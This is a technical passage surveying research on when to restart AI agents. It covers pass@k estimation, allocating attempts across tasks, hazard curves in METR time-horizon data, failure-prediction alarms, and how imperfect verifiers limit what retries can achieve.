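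Kazdan and colleagues instead fit the distribution of success probabilities. If p varies between tasks according to Beta(a, b), the number of successes s in n attempts at one task has a *beta-binomial* distribution:

P(s successes in n) = C(n, s) · B(a + s, b + n − s) / B(a, b),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose which s attempts succeed. They find the a and b that make the observed counts most likely, then use the fitted distribution to calculate pass@k.

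This needs repeated attempts at the same tasks. With one attempt per task, every row of the table above produces the same data. With five attempts, tasks drawn from Beta(0.5, 2) would have no successes 51 percent of the time and five successes 2 percent of the time. If every task had p = 0.20, these figures would be 33 percent and 0.03 percent. The fitted distribution can also be used to estimate each task's success probability. After five failures, the expected success probability of a task from Beta(0.5, 2) is 0.5/7.5, or 6.7 percent, which is more reasonable than zero or the benchmark's average of 20 percent.

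The hardest tasks matter most at large k, so Kazdan and colleagues give each new attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the task with the fewest attempts. They tested the method on records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems, using a small part of the data to predict pass@k for k up to 1,000. Across the models and datasets they tried, their predictions were closer to the measured values than those from the straight-line method or from the earlier fitting method of Schaeffer and colleagues, which were too low at large k.

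The prediction still depends on the shape of the beta distribution near zero, where there is little data. A beta distribution assigns no probability to p = 0, so it predicts that the agent will eventually solve every task, which is false if some tasks are broken and impossible to solve. Five failures in a row are almost as likely on a task with p = 0.001 as on an impossible one, so we can't distinguish them from a small sample. Even with 10,000 attempts per problem, Kazdan and colleagues could not measure probabilities below about 1 in 10,000.

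### Spreading attempts across tasks

Differences between tasks can be useful to someone with many tasks and one shared budget. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a policy called Reset-and-Discard, in which the model attempts every unsolved task once per round and drops the tasks it solves. The paper compares this with "solve-to-completion", in which the model keeps trying one task until it succeeds before starting the next.

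Working in rounds is better because each failure is evidence that a task is hard. If success probabilities across tasks follow a Beta(0.5, 2) distribution, an attempt at an untried task has a 20 percent chance of success. That chance falls to 14 percent after one failure and 4 percent after nine. The next attempt should therefore go to an untried task as long as any remain.

The theorem covers a more general policy, which makes up to m attempts at a task before moving on. If the pool of tasks is very large, the mean number of attempts per solved task is

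[1 + (1 − F(1)) + … + (1 − F(m − 1))] / F(m),

where F(m) is the average pass@m over the pool. Meir and colleagues prove that this never falls as m increases, whatever the distribution of difficulty, so moving on after every attempt is optimal. For Beta(0.5, 2), a solved task takes 5 attempts on average if m is 1, and 9.7 if m is 10. If the model never moves on from an unsolved task, the mean is infinite.

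An infinite mean slows progress under solve-to-completion. When a is below 1, the number of tasks solved grows only as the a-th power of the number of attempts, so with a = 0.5, solving twice as many tasks takes four times as many attempts. Under Reset-and-Discard, the number solved grows in proportion to the number of attempts until the pool of tasks runs low. With 100 tasks whose success probabilities are drawn from Beta(0.5, 2), three rounds of Reset-and-Discard take about 249 attempts and solve about 39 tasks, while solve-to-completion solves about 7 with the same number of attempts.

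Meir and colleagues tested both policies by replaying recorded attempts in random order. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, they replayed 164 attempts by a small Llama model. Reset-and-Discard solved 64 percent of the problems and solve-to-completion solved 9 percent. They also used 250 recorded attempts at each of 266 software issues from SWE-bench Lite, where an attempt is a full run of a coding agent. Reset-and-Discard took 922 attempts to solve a quarter of the issues, and solve-to-completion took 16,165. Across targets from 5 to 25 percent, solve-to-completion needed 17 to 36 times as many attempts as Reset-and-Discard.

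These ratios are large in large part because the comparison policy never gives up on a task. An evaluator who allows five attempts per task already avoids the worst of the waste. The advantage of working in rounds also nearly disappears once the budget is large enough to solve almost everything. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a budget averaging one attempt per problem, the small Llama model solved 81 percent when it worked in rounds and 34 percent when it worked on each problem until it was solved. With three attempts per problem, it solved 99.0 and 98.3 percent, respectively.

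Reset-and-Discard uses the same formula as expected runtime under a fixed cutoff, E[min(T, t)]/F(t), but with F pooled across tasks. Each reset therefore brings in a different task, which may be easier, whereas a restart under a single task's F retries the same task. If a company needs one particular bug fixed and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.20, the fix takes five attempts on average, whether or not the agent works on easier bugs in between.

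The theorem also treats an attempt as a fixed unit, so it determines which task should get the next attempt but not how long that attempt should last. An evaluator could use each task's runtime distribution to choose a cutoff for its attempts, and then divide the attempts among the tasks in rounds.

### A dispute over time horizons

Researchers have also disagreed about whether a pooled curve shows a falling hazard in METR's time-horizon data. The curve S(t) is the probability that an agent completes a task that takes a human t minutes. Here the hazard is the chance that the agent *fails* in the next minute of a task, measured in the time a human would need.

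Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that this hazard is constant. If a task is a chain of small steps, each with the same chance of ruining the attempt, then doubling its length squares the probability of success. Success therefore falls exponentially with task length, and the 50 percent time horizon is the agent's half-life. Under this model, the 80 percent horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, of the 50 percent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data at the time, METR estimated these horizons at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction, given the noise.

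In a blog post in January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ).

The hazard of failing is constant if κ is 1, falls during a task if κ is below 1, and rises if it is above 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. The post suggested that an agent that survives the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail later, and that this effect is stronger in humans. Even so, the Weibull fitted no better overall than METR's logistic curve, as each gave the better fit for seven models.

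In February 2026, Ord accepted the new result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. Replacing a constant hazard with a declining one matters most for high reliability. For an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 10 hours, a constant hazard implies a 99 percent horizon of about 9 minutes, while κ = 0.6 implies about 31 seconds. Ord also notes that the Weibull gives a 99 percent horizon one twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and that the data cannot show which is right.

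Ord and Hamilton had both noticed the problem that undermines the conclusion. Ord warned in a footnote to his 2025 paper that averaging tasks with different constant hazards would make the hazard appear to fall. Hamilton wrote that a task's length and difficulty are nearly inseparable in the data.

In November 2026, Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved how little the curve can show. METR's fitted curve has the form

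S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50 percent horizon and β sets the steepness. Whenever β is 1 or less, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards of failing can produce exactly this curve. The case β = 1 is easy to check. Let each task have its own constant hazard λ, and let the hazards follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/h. The average success rate at length t is

∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) · h e^(−λh) dλ = h/(h + t) = 1/(1 + t/h).

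Tasks with high hazards make the average success rate fall quickly at short lengths. At longer lengths, most of the remaining successes come from tasks with low hazards, so the curve flattens. For METR's curve, β is 1 or less exactly when the 80 percent horizon is at most a quarter of the 50 percent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the ratio was almost exactly a quarter.

Zhao's result also covers tasks whose hazards change over time. If every task has a Weibull hazard with the same shape w, and tasks differ only in a multiplier on that hazard, a fitted κ of 0.6 is compatible with any w of 0.6 or more, including a constant hazard (w = 1) and a steeply rising one. In one simulation where every task had a constant hazard, fitting a Weibull to the pooled results gave κ = 0.53. We would therefore expect values below 1, like Hamilton's, from differences between tasks alone, but his values do not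 rule out a falling hazard.

There is good evidence that tasks that take humans the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for AI. METR reports that time horizons for visual computer-use tasks are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that, even among software tasks, difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take a human 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, although it rises steadily outside that range. The paper's model allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. It also includes a beta-binomial term, because an agent's repeated attempts at a task agree with each other more closely than its general ability and the task's difficulty would predict.

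### What repeated attempts add

Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate the two explanations. If every task of a given length has the same success probability, two attempts at one task are no more likely to both succeed than attempts at two different tasks. If the tasks differ in difficulty, successes cluster on the easier ones.

Zhao turns this into an estimate of w. Suppose a task with difficulty z has a success probability of exp(−z(t/s)^w), where s is a fixed scale. Two independent attempts both succeed with probability exp(−2z(t/s)^w). Doubling the exponent has the same effect as multiplying t by 2^(1/w). So, averaged over tasks,

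P(two attempts both succeed at length t) = S(2^(1/w) · t).

If the hazard of failing is constant within tasks (w = 1), two attempts at the same one-hour task should both succeed as often as a single attempt at a two-hour task. If w is 2, they should both succeed as often as a single attempt at a task of about 85 minutes. On a curve with β = 0.8, two attempts at a task at the 50 percent horizon both succeed 33 percent of the time if w is 0.8, 36 percent if w is 1, and 43 percent if w is 2, although the curve for single attempts is the same in all three cases.

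Zhao applied this to METR's two public data releases. In the main analyses, no model's 95 percent interval clearly indicated a falling hazard, and the intervals for all five leading models in the older release indicated a rising one. Zhao then compared only attempts made at different times, to reduce the effect of conditions shared by attempts launched together. The newer release had enough data to do this for five leading models, and three of them also showed a rising hazard. But when Zhao used only tasks whose human times METR had measured rather than estimated, none of the ten leading models in the newer release showed a clear rise.

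The estimate also assumes that longer tasks are no harder per minute than shorter ones. If the 8-hour tasks in a benchmark come from harder projects than the 10-minute tasks, the hazard will appear to rise even if it is constant within every task.

### The prefix assumption

Treating w as the shape of the hazard within a task requires what Zhao calls the *prefix assumption*, that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Benchmarks such as METR's cannot test this directly, because each task has only one length and its result records only whether the agent completed it. Zhao proved that if these results are compatible with the prefix assumption, no analysis of them can detect that the assumption is false. For example, if early steps are harder in longer tasks, success falls faster with length, but a rising hazard within tasks could produce exactly the same fall.

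Zhao tested the assumption on an arithmetic task in which the model starts from a given number and repeatedly multiplies and adds, using two lists of coefficients. The first 24 steps of the 48-step version are identical to the 24-step version. In the first experiment, the open model Qwen3-8B tried 100 instances eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. Three further experiments also found a drop, including one with a second model, gpt-oss-20b, at lengths of 48 and 96.

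Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists in the prompt. The difference was small when Zhao kept the lists at 48 entries, changed the number of steps requested, and added one sentence of instructions. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the effect.

The prefix assumption can therefore be wrong, and when it is wrong in this way, the hazard of failing appears to rise faster than it does. This weakens the evidence for a rising hazard in METR's data, although tests of two models on one arithmetic task cannot establish how large the effect is for agents. Zhao found that errors did accumulate faster in the second half of the 48-step runs on at least some instances. This comparison does not need the prefix assumption because it uses two points in the same runs.

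Benchmark designers could settle the question for their own tasks by recording whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint. They would also need tasks whose early steps are the same at different lengths. The most direct test is to run the same task at two lengths.

### Human minutes cannot set a cutoff

None of these results determines when to restart an agent, because they measure time by how long tasks take humans. Choosing a restart cutoff requires F(t), which depends on the agent's own spending. Neither Nguyen and Fithian's analysis nor METR's accounts for how long the agents take. The horizon curve would be the same whether an agent spent $2 or $200 on a task that takes a human two hours.

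A rising failure hazard is also no reason to stop early. In Zhao's arithmetic task, the model must get all 48 steps right, so it cannot succeed before the last one. Restarting at step 24, just before errors become more common, would discard the correct steps and reduce the probability of success to zero.

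## Do restarts help real agents?

Researchers have only recently begun testing restarts on language-model agents, mostly on coding tasks. In several of these tests, restarting solved fewer tasks than letting the attempt continue. Restarts did better when the budget covered many attempts, or when the new attempt could reuse the old one's work.

### One cutoff, two models

Jain and Vedam made 194 attempts at 19 SymPy issues over several experiments. After finding a small and doubtful gain for GPT-5.6 Luna with a 16-call cutoff on the first seven issues, they applied the same cutoff to DeepSeek V4 Flash on those issues, and to new Luna attempts at 12 others. Each policy had 30 calls per task, and all the results come from replaying recorded attempts:

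| Issues | Model | Restart after 16 calls | One 30-call attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First seven | Luna | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| First seven | DeepSeek | 26.3% | 68.6% |
| Seven more | Luna | 100% | 100% |
| Five harder ones | Luna | 0% | 4% |
| All 19 | Luna | 68.2% | 68.4% |

The cutoff lowered DeepSeek's success rate by 42.3 percentage points because DeepSeek works more slowly. On four of the seven issues, its fastest success took at least 19 calls. Luna solved the next seven issues within 15 calls every time, so the cutoff never took effect. On the five harder issues, only one of Luna's 25 attempts succeeded, at call 23, and a 16-call cutoff would have stopped it.

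Restarts can add successes only on tasks that the agent solves on some attempts and fails on others. Jain and Vedam's 103 comparisons were inconclusive because five attempts per task are too few to identify these tasks. With their method, it would take 90 failures in a row to establish that the agent's success probability on a task is below 10 percent.

### What a warning is worth

An evaluator could instead watch the attempt and restart only after a warning sign, such as the agent repeating the same command. Jain and Vedam derive how much an alarm of this kind gains. Consider one task and an attempt that is still running when the alarm either sounds or stays silent. The gain depends on four probabilities:

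- q is the probability that the attempt would succeed if it continued to the end of the budget.
- p is the probability that a fresh attempt would succeed with the budget that remains.
- τ, the true-positive rate, is the probability that the alarm sounds if the attempt would have failed.
- φ, the false-positive rate, is the probability that the alarm sounds if the attempt would have succeeded.

The attempt would fail with probability 1 − q. In that case the alarm sounds with probability τ, and the fresh attempt succeeds with probability p, which adds (1 − q)τp to the success rate. The attempt would succeed with probability q. In that case the alarm sounds with probability φ, and the fresh attempt fails with probability 1 − p, which subtracts qφ(1 − p). A silent alarm changes nothing, so the total gain is

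G = (1 − q)τp − qφ(1 − p).

The formula assumes that the alarm uses none of the budget and that the fresh attempt's outcome is independent of both the alarm and the old attempt.

Suppose q is 0.5, τ is 0.9 and φ is 0.1. Then 90 percent of alarms are correct, and the gain is 0.5p − 0.05. Restarting on an alarm lowers the success rate by 5 percentage points if a fresh attempt can never succeed in the remaining budget, and raises it by 35 points if a fresh attempt succeeds 80 percent of the time. The break-even value of p equals the share of alarms that are false, which is 10 percent here.

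Two special cases help interpret the experiments. An alarm that sounds at random has τ = φ and a gain of φ(p − q), so it does harm whenever a fresh attempt is less likely to succeed than the current one. If the two are equally likely to succeed (p = q), the gain is q(1 − q)(τ − φ), so the alarm helps only if it sounds more often on bad attempts than on good ones at the same task.

An alarm can be accurate across many tasks without this ability. Suppose an agent always solves half the tasks in a benchmark and never solves the rest. An alarm that sounds on every task the agent never solves predicts every failure correctly, but none of the restarts succeeds.

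### Can an alarm tell two attempts at one task apart?

Coding agents come fairly close to this extreme. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 147,002 recorded attempts at software issues by four combinations of model and agent software. They used the *intraclass correlation* to measure how strongly outcomes cluster by task. This correlation is 0 if two attempts at the same task agree no more often than attempts at different tasks, and 1 if they always agree. It ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 across the four combinations.

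They then tested whether the early part of an attempt predicts its outcome. They measured this with the *AUC*, the probability that a predictor gives a successful attempt a higher score than a failed one, where 0.5 is chance. The pooled AUC compares attempts at any tasks, while the within-task AUC compares only attempts at the same task. To show how much the two can differ, they built a predictor whose only input was how often other attempts at the same task had succeeded. It had a pooled AUC of 0.97 and a within-task AUC of 0.50.

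The real predictors used the first 20,000 tokens of an attempt. One counted actions such as edits, test runs and repeated commands. Another used similar counts but was trained only on pairs of successful and failed attempts at the same task. The third was a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, fine-tuned on the same kind of pairs and tested on 32,406 attempts. All three had within-task AUCs of about 0.50. In the largest set, 88 percent of the attempts had already run a test by then and 33 percent had made an edit, so the predictors had some activity to use.

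In the largest set, the within-task AUC of the action counts rose later, to 0.54 at 40,000 tokens and 0.56 at 60,000. By 60,000 tokens, only 23 percent of the attempts were still running, and the others had ended, so there was nothing left to restart. Even at the end of an attempt, the overlap between the agent's edits and the reference solution gave a within-task AUC of only 0.62.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports the same gap between pooled and within-task prediction, on one of the same sets of attempts and on other benchmarks. It concludes that moving budget between tasks works better than stopping individual attempts.

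This issue also affects predictions about single answers. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) examined 192,000 answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. A measure of each problem's difficulty that ignored the answer's text had a pooled AUC of 0.87. Bulut also rebuilt a published predictor that uses the model's internal activity during the first four tokens. Its AUC was 0.85 across problems but 0.50 between answers to the same problem.

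These results cover only the predictors tested, and a better one might detect a signal they missed. But a high pooled score is weak evidence that an alarm can identify which attempts to restart.

### Continuing under the same token limit

Srinivasan and colleagues also used their recorded attempts to compare restarting with continuing. Each attempt ran for 20,000 tokens. One policy then stopped the half of the attempts with the lowest predicted chance of success, and another stopped half at random. A stopped attempt gave way to a randomly chosen recorded attempt at the same task. The old and new attempts together could use 75,000 tokens:

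| Agent software and model | Continue | Restart half at random | Restart the lower-scoring half |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 46.2% | 42.0% | 41.5% |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 | 28.7% | 18.7% | 20.7% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.5 | 27.2% | 19.4% | 20.2% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.1% | 36.4% | 35.8% |

Continuing did best in all four sets. For SWE-agent, restarting half the attempts lowered the success rate by 10 points, so by the formula for a random alarm, p must have been about 20 points below q. A fresh attempt with 55,000 tokens solved the task roughly 9 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for an attempt that kept its first 20,000 tokens of work.

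Restarting does worse than continuing here because the new attempt has less budget and the agent has to use part of it to explore the project again. Restarting also did not save tokens. With SWE-agent, continuing used 68,100 tokens on average, and restarting the lower-scoring half used 69,900.

For the two Qwen3.5 agents, restarts chosen by the predictor worked better than random ones, even though the predictor couldn't rank attempts at the same task. Srinivasan and colleagues explained this by splitting the difference into the part that came from restarting more often on some tasks than on others and the part that came from choosing between attempts at the same task. For SWE-agent, the choice of tasks accounted for 1.75 of the 1.98 points. The predictor tended to stop attempts at hard tasks, where there were fewer successes to lose. A comparison with random restarts alone would have made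 this look like a useful restart policy.

They varied the share of attempts stopped and the total token limit, which gave 224 combinations across the two policies and four sets. In 216 of them, continuing had a higher success rate, used fewer tokens, or both, and was worse on neither. Seven were ties. In the last, restarting raised the success rate by less than 0.01 points and used 376 more tokens per task.

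Half of these combinations had limits of 30,000 or 50,000 tokens. Restarts had little chance there because between 91 and 100 percent of attempts needed more tokens than a restart would have left. The 112 combinations with limits of 75,000 or 100,000 tokens are a fairer test, and continuing did better than restarting in 111 of them. Each of the 112 allowed only one restart, at 20,000 tokens.

Measuring runtime in tokens may also have made restarts look worse. Srinivasan and colleagues counted each token of the transcript once, but the model rereads the transcript at every step, so the first 20,000 tokens of an attempt usually cost less than 20,000 later tokens. Restarts might do somewhat better in a comparison by dollars spent.

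Bulut found that continuing worked better than restarting in mathematical reasoning too. Bulut had two small open models work on problems from the MATH benchmark, cut off their reasoning at various points, and sampled new continuations. In nine cases, these could be compared with fresh attempts that had the same total number of tokens, including those already used for the old reasoning. Continuing succeeded more often in all nine, by a median of 31 percentage points. But Bulut had selected these cases because continuations from the last cutoff point usually succeeded, so they are weak evidence about attempts that are stuck.

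### Measuring an attempt's remaining chances

The best way to decide whether to restart is to measure the chance of success both from the agent's current state and from a fresh start. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* for 47 failed attempts by Qwen3.6-27B at SWE-bench Verified tasks. They restored the agent's files and conversation to their state after a given step, let the agent continue from there many times, and counted the successes. They repeated this at many steps, using an average of 331 continuations per failed attempt.

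The agent had 100 steps per task. Shen and colleagues set the restart point at the first step where a fresh attempt with the remaining steps was at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than continuing. They calculated that restarting there would raise the success rate on the affected tasks from 44 to 57 percent, while restarting every attempt at step 10 would lower it to 37 percent.

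They checked the first result by running 240 new attempts from the calculated restart points, and 39 percent succeeded. The predicted rate was 45 percent, and the estimated rate for continuing without a restart was 26 percent. The estimate for continuing may be somewhat low, because a search for steps with poor prospects also picks out steps where the sample happened to be unlucky.

These restarts came at step 7 on average, so they discarded little work and left almost the whole budget. In the coding replays by Srinivasan and colleagues, the restart came later, after 20,000 of 75,000 tokens. A second agent, the weaker Qwen3.5-9B, gained only 5 points from restarts at the measured times. It rarely solved tasks in a few steps, and nearly half of its attempts hit the 100-step limit.

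The 13-point gain is closer to an upper limit than to a realistic estimate for a working system. Shen and colleagues measured only failed attempts, and assumed that their policy would never restart an attempt that was going to succeed. They also chose tasks that the agent had solved in two to six of eight attempts. Only 21 of the 150 tasks qualified, while the agent solved 77 every time and never solved 28. A 13-point gain on those 21 tasks is a gain of less than 2 points across all 150. Someone with enough compute to run 331 continuations could also have used it to make more attempts.

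A cheaper signal would have to come from reading the attempt. Shen and colleagues gave complete records of the attempts to four OpenAI language models and asked each to mark the first mistake. Restarting at the marked step lowered the success rate by 3 to 8 points, depending on the judge. One cause was that some marks came too late, and o3's marks led to restarts after 44 steps on average. The other was that the newest judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, marked mistakes in 8 of 10 successful attempts, where restarting would often have turned success into failure.

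At two-thirds of the marked steps, the agent's chance of success did not fall. The largest fall typically came 28 percent of the way through an attempt, and in 35 of the 47 cases the agent had not yet made an edit or was just making its first. In one attempt, a file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the code. Nine of 32 continuations from before that step succeeded, compared with none of 32 from after it.

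This resembles the early wrong choices that produce long runs in backtracking solvers. But only 17 of the 47 failures had a single large fall. In the other 30, the chance of success declined in several smaller steps. The early falls help explain why monitors find so little. An agent's chance of success can drop sharply when it misreads a file, but at that moment the record contains only an ordinary file read.

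### Keeping the abandoned work

If lost work is a major drawback of restarting, a new attempt could start with some of the old one's results. The new attempt would then not start from a clean state, so it would not be independent of the old one, and F(t) would no longer describe it.

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that restarts a coding agent when failure looks likely, as judged by a small language model from the issue and the agent's latest eight steps. The new attempt begins with an empty conversation, the original files, and a tool that can display, apply or remove the old attempt's edits. The instructions describe these edits as unverified. Wang and colleagues had noticed that written summaries of the old attempt tended to make the new one repeat the same faulty reasoning.

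Qwen3.6-27B solved 66.6 percent of SWE-bench Verified test tasks without the system and 71.8 percent with it. It solved 66.8 percent when the same alarm triggered a restart that discarded the earlier edits.

The published rates let us see where the difference comes from. Out of every 100 attempts, the alarm stopped about 39, of which 23 would have failed and 16 would have succeeded:

| Type of restart | Failures turned into successes | Successes turned into failures | Net gain |
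|---|---|---|---|
| Without the old edits | 4.6 | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| With the old edits available | 6.6 | 1.4 | 5.2 |

Most of the improvement came from false alarms, where the old attempt had been on the right track. The new attempt could usually reuse the old one's edits and finish the task.

The first row also shows the effect of clustering by task. Fresh attempts succeeded only 20 percent of the time after correct alarms and 73 percent after false ones. The alarm had largely picked out hard tasks, as we would expect from the within-task results of Srinivasan and colleagues. If all the tasks were equally hard, a fresh attempt would succeed 66.6 percent of the time, and the alarm formula would give a gain of nearly 10 points.

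Two other models also improved when the alarm was set to stop about 10 percent of the attempts that would have succeeded. Qwen3.5-9B rose from 48.2 to 52.2 percent, and Gemma4-31B from 62.2 to 65.2 percent. When restarted without the old edits, they reached 50.8 and 64.0 percent, respectively.

The restart methods used more tokens than single attempts, partly because each new attempt could take up to 100 more steps. For Qwen3.6-27B, the version that kept edits used 43.8 percent more tokens, and the version that discarded them used 18.2 percent more. Some of the extra tokens were spent on the old attempt, because after an alarm the system waits for the agent's next edit and then for five steps without another before restarting. When Wang and colleagues removed this wait, the share of false alarms that ended in failure rose from 8.8 to 18.8 percent. Part of the benefit of keeping edits therefore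 comes from letting the old attempt continue.

Jain and Vedam tried something similar without success. When an agent sent three invalid tool calls in a row, they erased its conversation but left its edited files in place. They tested this on four hard tasks, with 20 attempts for each version. The normal agent solved one and the modified agent solved none, while the average cost rose by 57 percent. The modified agent stopped failing with invalid calls but kept working until it ran out of budget.

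This does not contradict Wang and colleagues. Jain and Vedam's agents had to keep the old edits, which may have been wrong. Their tasks were also so hard that a fresh attempt almost never succeeded, so any kind of recovery was unlikely to help. On the same four tasks, Jain and Vedam tried 19 combinations of edits from pairs of failed attempts, and none passed the tests. Four further attempts that could read all the failed edits for their task also failed.

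*Why Retrying Fails* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for at least erasing the conversation before a retry. It models an agent whose earlier failure stays in its context and contaminates the next try. In this model, clearing the context always reduces the number of attempts needed. But Jain and Vedam's result suggests that a clean conversation is not enough when the files may be wrong.

### When the budget covers many attempts

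In the coding replays, the budget often covered little more than one attempt. Restarts are more likely to help when the budget covers several, because the agent will start again anyway and the only choice is how long to run each attempt.

*GainCtrl* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studied this case in three simulated environments: science experiments, household chores and online shopping. Attempts were short, with limits of 10 to 30 steps. At set points, a small statistical model used the actions so far to predict how much the attempt could still improve on the best score. If the predicted improvement was too small, the agent started over. The final result was the best score from any attempt.

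They replayed 15 recorded attempts at each of 200 tasks in each of three environments, for three models. With a budget equivalent to up to five full attempts per task, stopping weak attempts raised the average score in all nine combinations of model and environment, by 1.7 to 9.1 points out of 100. In the shopping environment, for example, the smallest model's score rose from 22.7 to 31.5. An adapted version of Wang and colleagues' alarm did better than full-length attempts in six of the nine combinations.

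This is the best evidence so far that clean restarts can help agents on the same average token budget, but it doesn't show why they help. Because the budget is averaged over tasks, tokens saved on hopeless tasks can go to extra attempts at others. The gain could therefore come from dividing tokens better between tasks, even if the predictor can't recognise a bad attempt. The main comparison also doesn't include a fixed, shorter step limit, which might have achieved some of the same gain without a predictor.

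McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the tokens. The ten runs counted as a success if any of them succeeded. In the language of restarts, this compares an uninterrupted attempt with a cutoff at a tenth of the budget. The averages over six models were as follows:

| Benchmark | Total token limit | One run | Ten runs | Total limit at which ten runs take the lead |
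|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

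The first two benchmarks are *stateless*. The model answers a question without tools, so a fresh run has little to rebuild. The other three are *stateful*, meaning the agent works in an environment where files and results build up over many steps. On these, ten runs beat one long run only when the total budget was very large. On SWE-Bench Pro, one long run was better until each of the ten runs had 2.3 to 3 million tokens.

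The advantage of several runs was smaller for newer models. On FrontierMath, the three most recent models, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, did better with one long run, although this subset has only 12 problems. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks that METR published in 2024, agents of the time generally did better with several shorter runs. If models keep getting better at using long runs, a cutoff chosen for an older model will tend to be too short for its successor.

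### Attempts that end by themselves

Many agent runs end well before reaching their token limit. In the experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, a run ended once the agent had submitted three equivalent answers in a row. When agents received no feedback on their answers, 98 percent of runs on Humanity's Last Exam and all runs on HealthBench ended this way. The single long run therefore left much of its token limit unused, and the ten shorter runs could use more tokens in total. Part of their advantage on these benchmarks probably comes from using more tokens.

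Using unspent budget for restarts does not always help much, however. On SWE-Bench Pro, 92 percent of runs without feedback also ended with repeated answers, yet ten runs added only 2.8 points, perhaps because agents often repeated their mistakes.

Restarting after an attempt has failed is much safer than interrupting one that is still running. A failed attempt has no success to lose, so q is zero in the alarm formula and the gain is p. Jain and Vedam could separate the two cases on their four hard tasks with a budget of 60 calls, where invalid tool calls ended most attempts. A single attempt per task succeeded 5 percent of the time. In replay, restarting after every 30 calls raised this to 9 percent. A policy that restarted only after a breakdown also reached 9 percent, so the whole gain came from calls that broken attempts had left unused.

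This kind of breakdown is easy to detect. A wrong submission also leaves budget unused, but the evaluator can use it for another attempt only if the verifier rejects the answer.

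## What changes when success cannot be checked reliably?

Restart theory assumes that we recognise a correct solution as soon as an attempt produces one, as with the Las Vegas algorithms it was developed for. Most checks on an agent's work are less reliable. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer, the retries stop and the task stays unsolved, even if there is budget left.

### Why more retries do not help

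Suppose each attempt is correct with probability p, and the verifier accepts every correct answer but also accepts a wrong one with probability f. An attempt then ends in a correct acceptance with probability p and in a false acceptance with probability (1 − p)f. Otherwise we try again from the same position. The probability that the first accepted answer is correct is therefore

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

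If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of being correct (p) and the verifier accepts 2 percent of wrong answers (f), 1,000 attempts produce on average 50 correct answers and 19 wrong ones that the verifier accepts. The accepted answer is correct 50/69 of the time, or about 72 percent, however many retries we allow.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the formula for a limit of N attempts. The chance of ending with a correct answer is the share above times the chance that the verifier accepts anything at all. For the same p and f:

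| Attempts allowed | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Nothing accepted | Correct answer with a perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2% | 93% | 5% |
| 10 | 37% | 14% | 49% | 40% |
| 100 | 72% | 28% | 0.1% | 99% |

The verifier's mistakes matter little over the first few attempts, but they limit the success rate that restarts can eventually reach, especially on harder tasks. With the false-acceptance rate f still at 2 percent, 98 percent of accepted answers are correct when the chance of success per attempt, p, is 50 percent, but only 34 percent are when p is 1 percent. On an impossible task, the verifier accepts a wrong answer within 100 attempts 87 percent of the time.

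Checking an attempt after every step saves money with a perfect verifier, but it gives an imperfect one more chances to accept a wrong attempt. If the verifier has a 2 percent chance of accepting a wrong attempt at each check, and its errors are independent, the probability that it accepts the attempt at some point in 30 checks is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or 45 percent. The real figure is probably lower, because verifiers tend to give successive versions of the same work the same verdict.

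### How many attempts are worth making

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. They used the original tests as the verifier and much larger test suites to check which accepted programs were correct. Several weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited retries, because too many of their accepted programs were wrong.

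The same study also assigned a value of 1 to each correct program and a penalty to each wrong program that was accepted, with no penalty for attempts. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models plotted. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to try. Easy problems are solved early, so later acceptances come mostly from hard problems, where a larger share of accepted programs are wrong.

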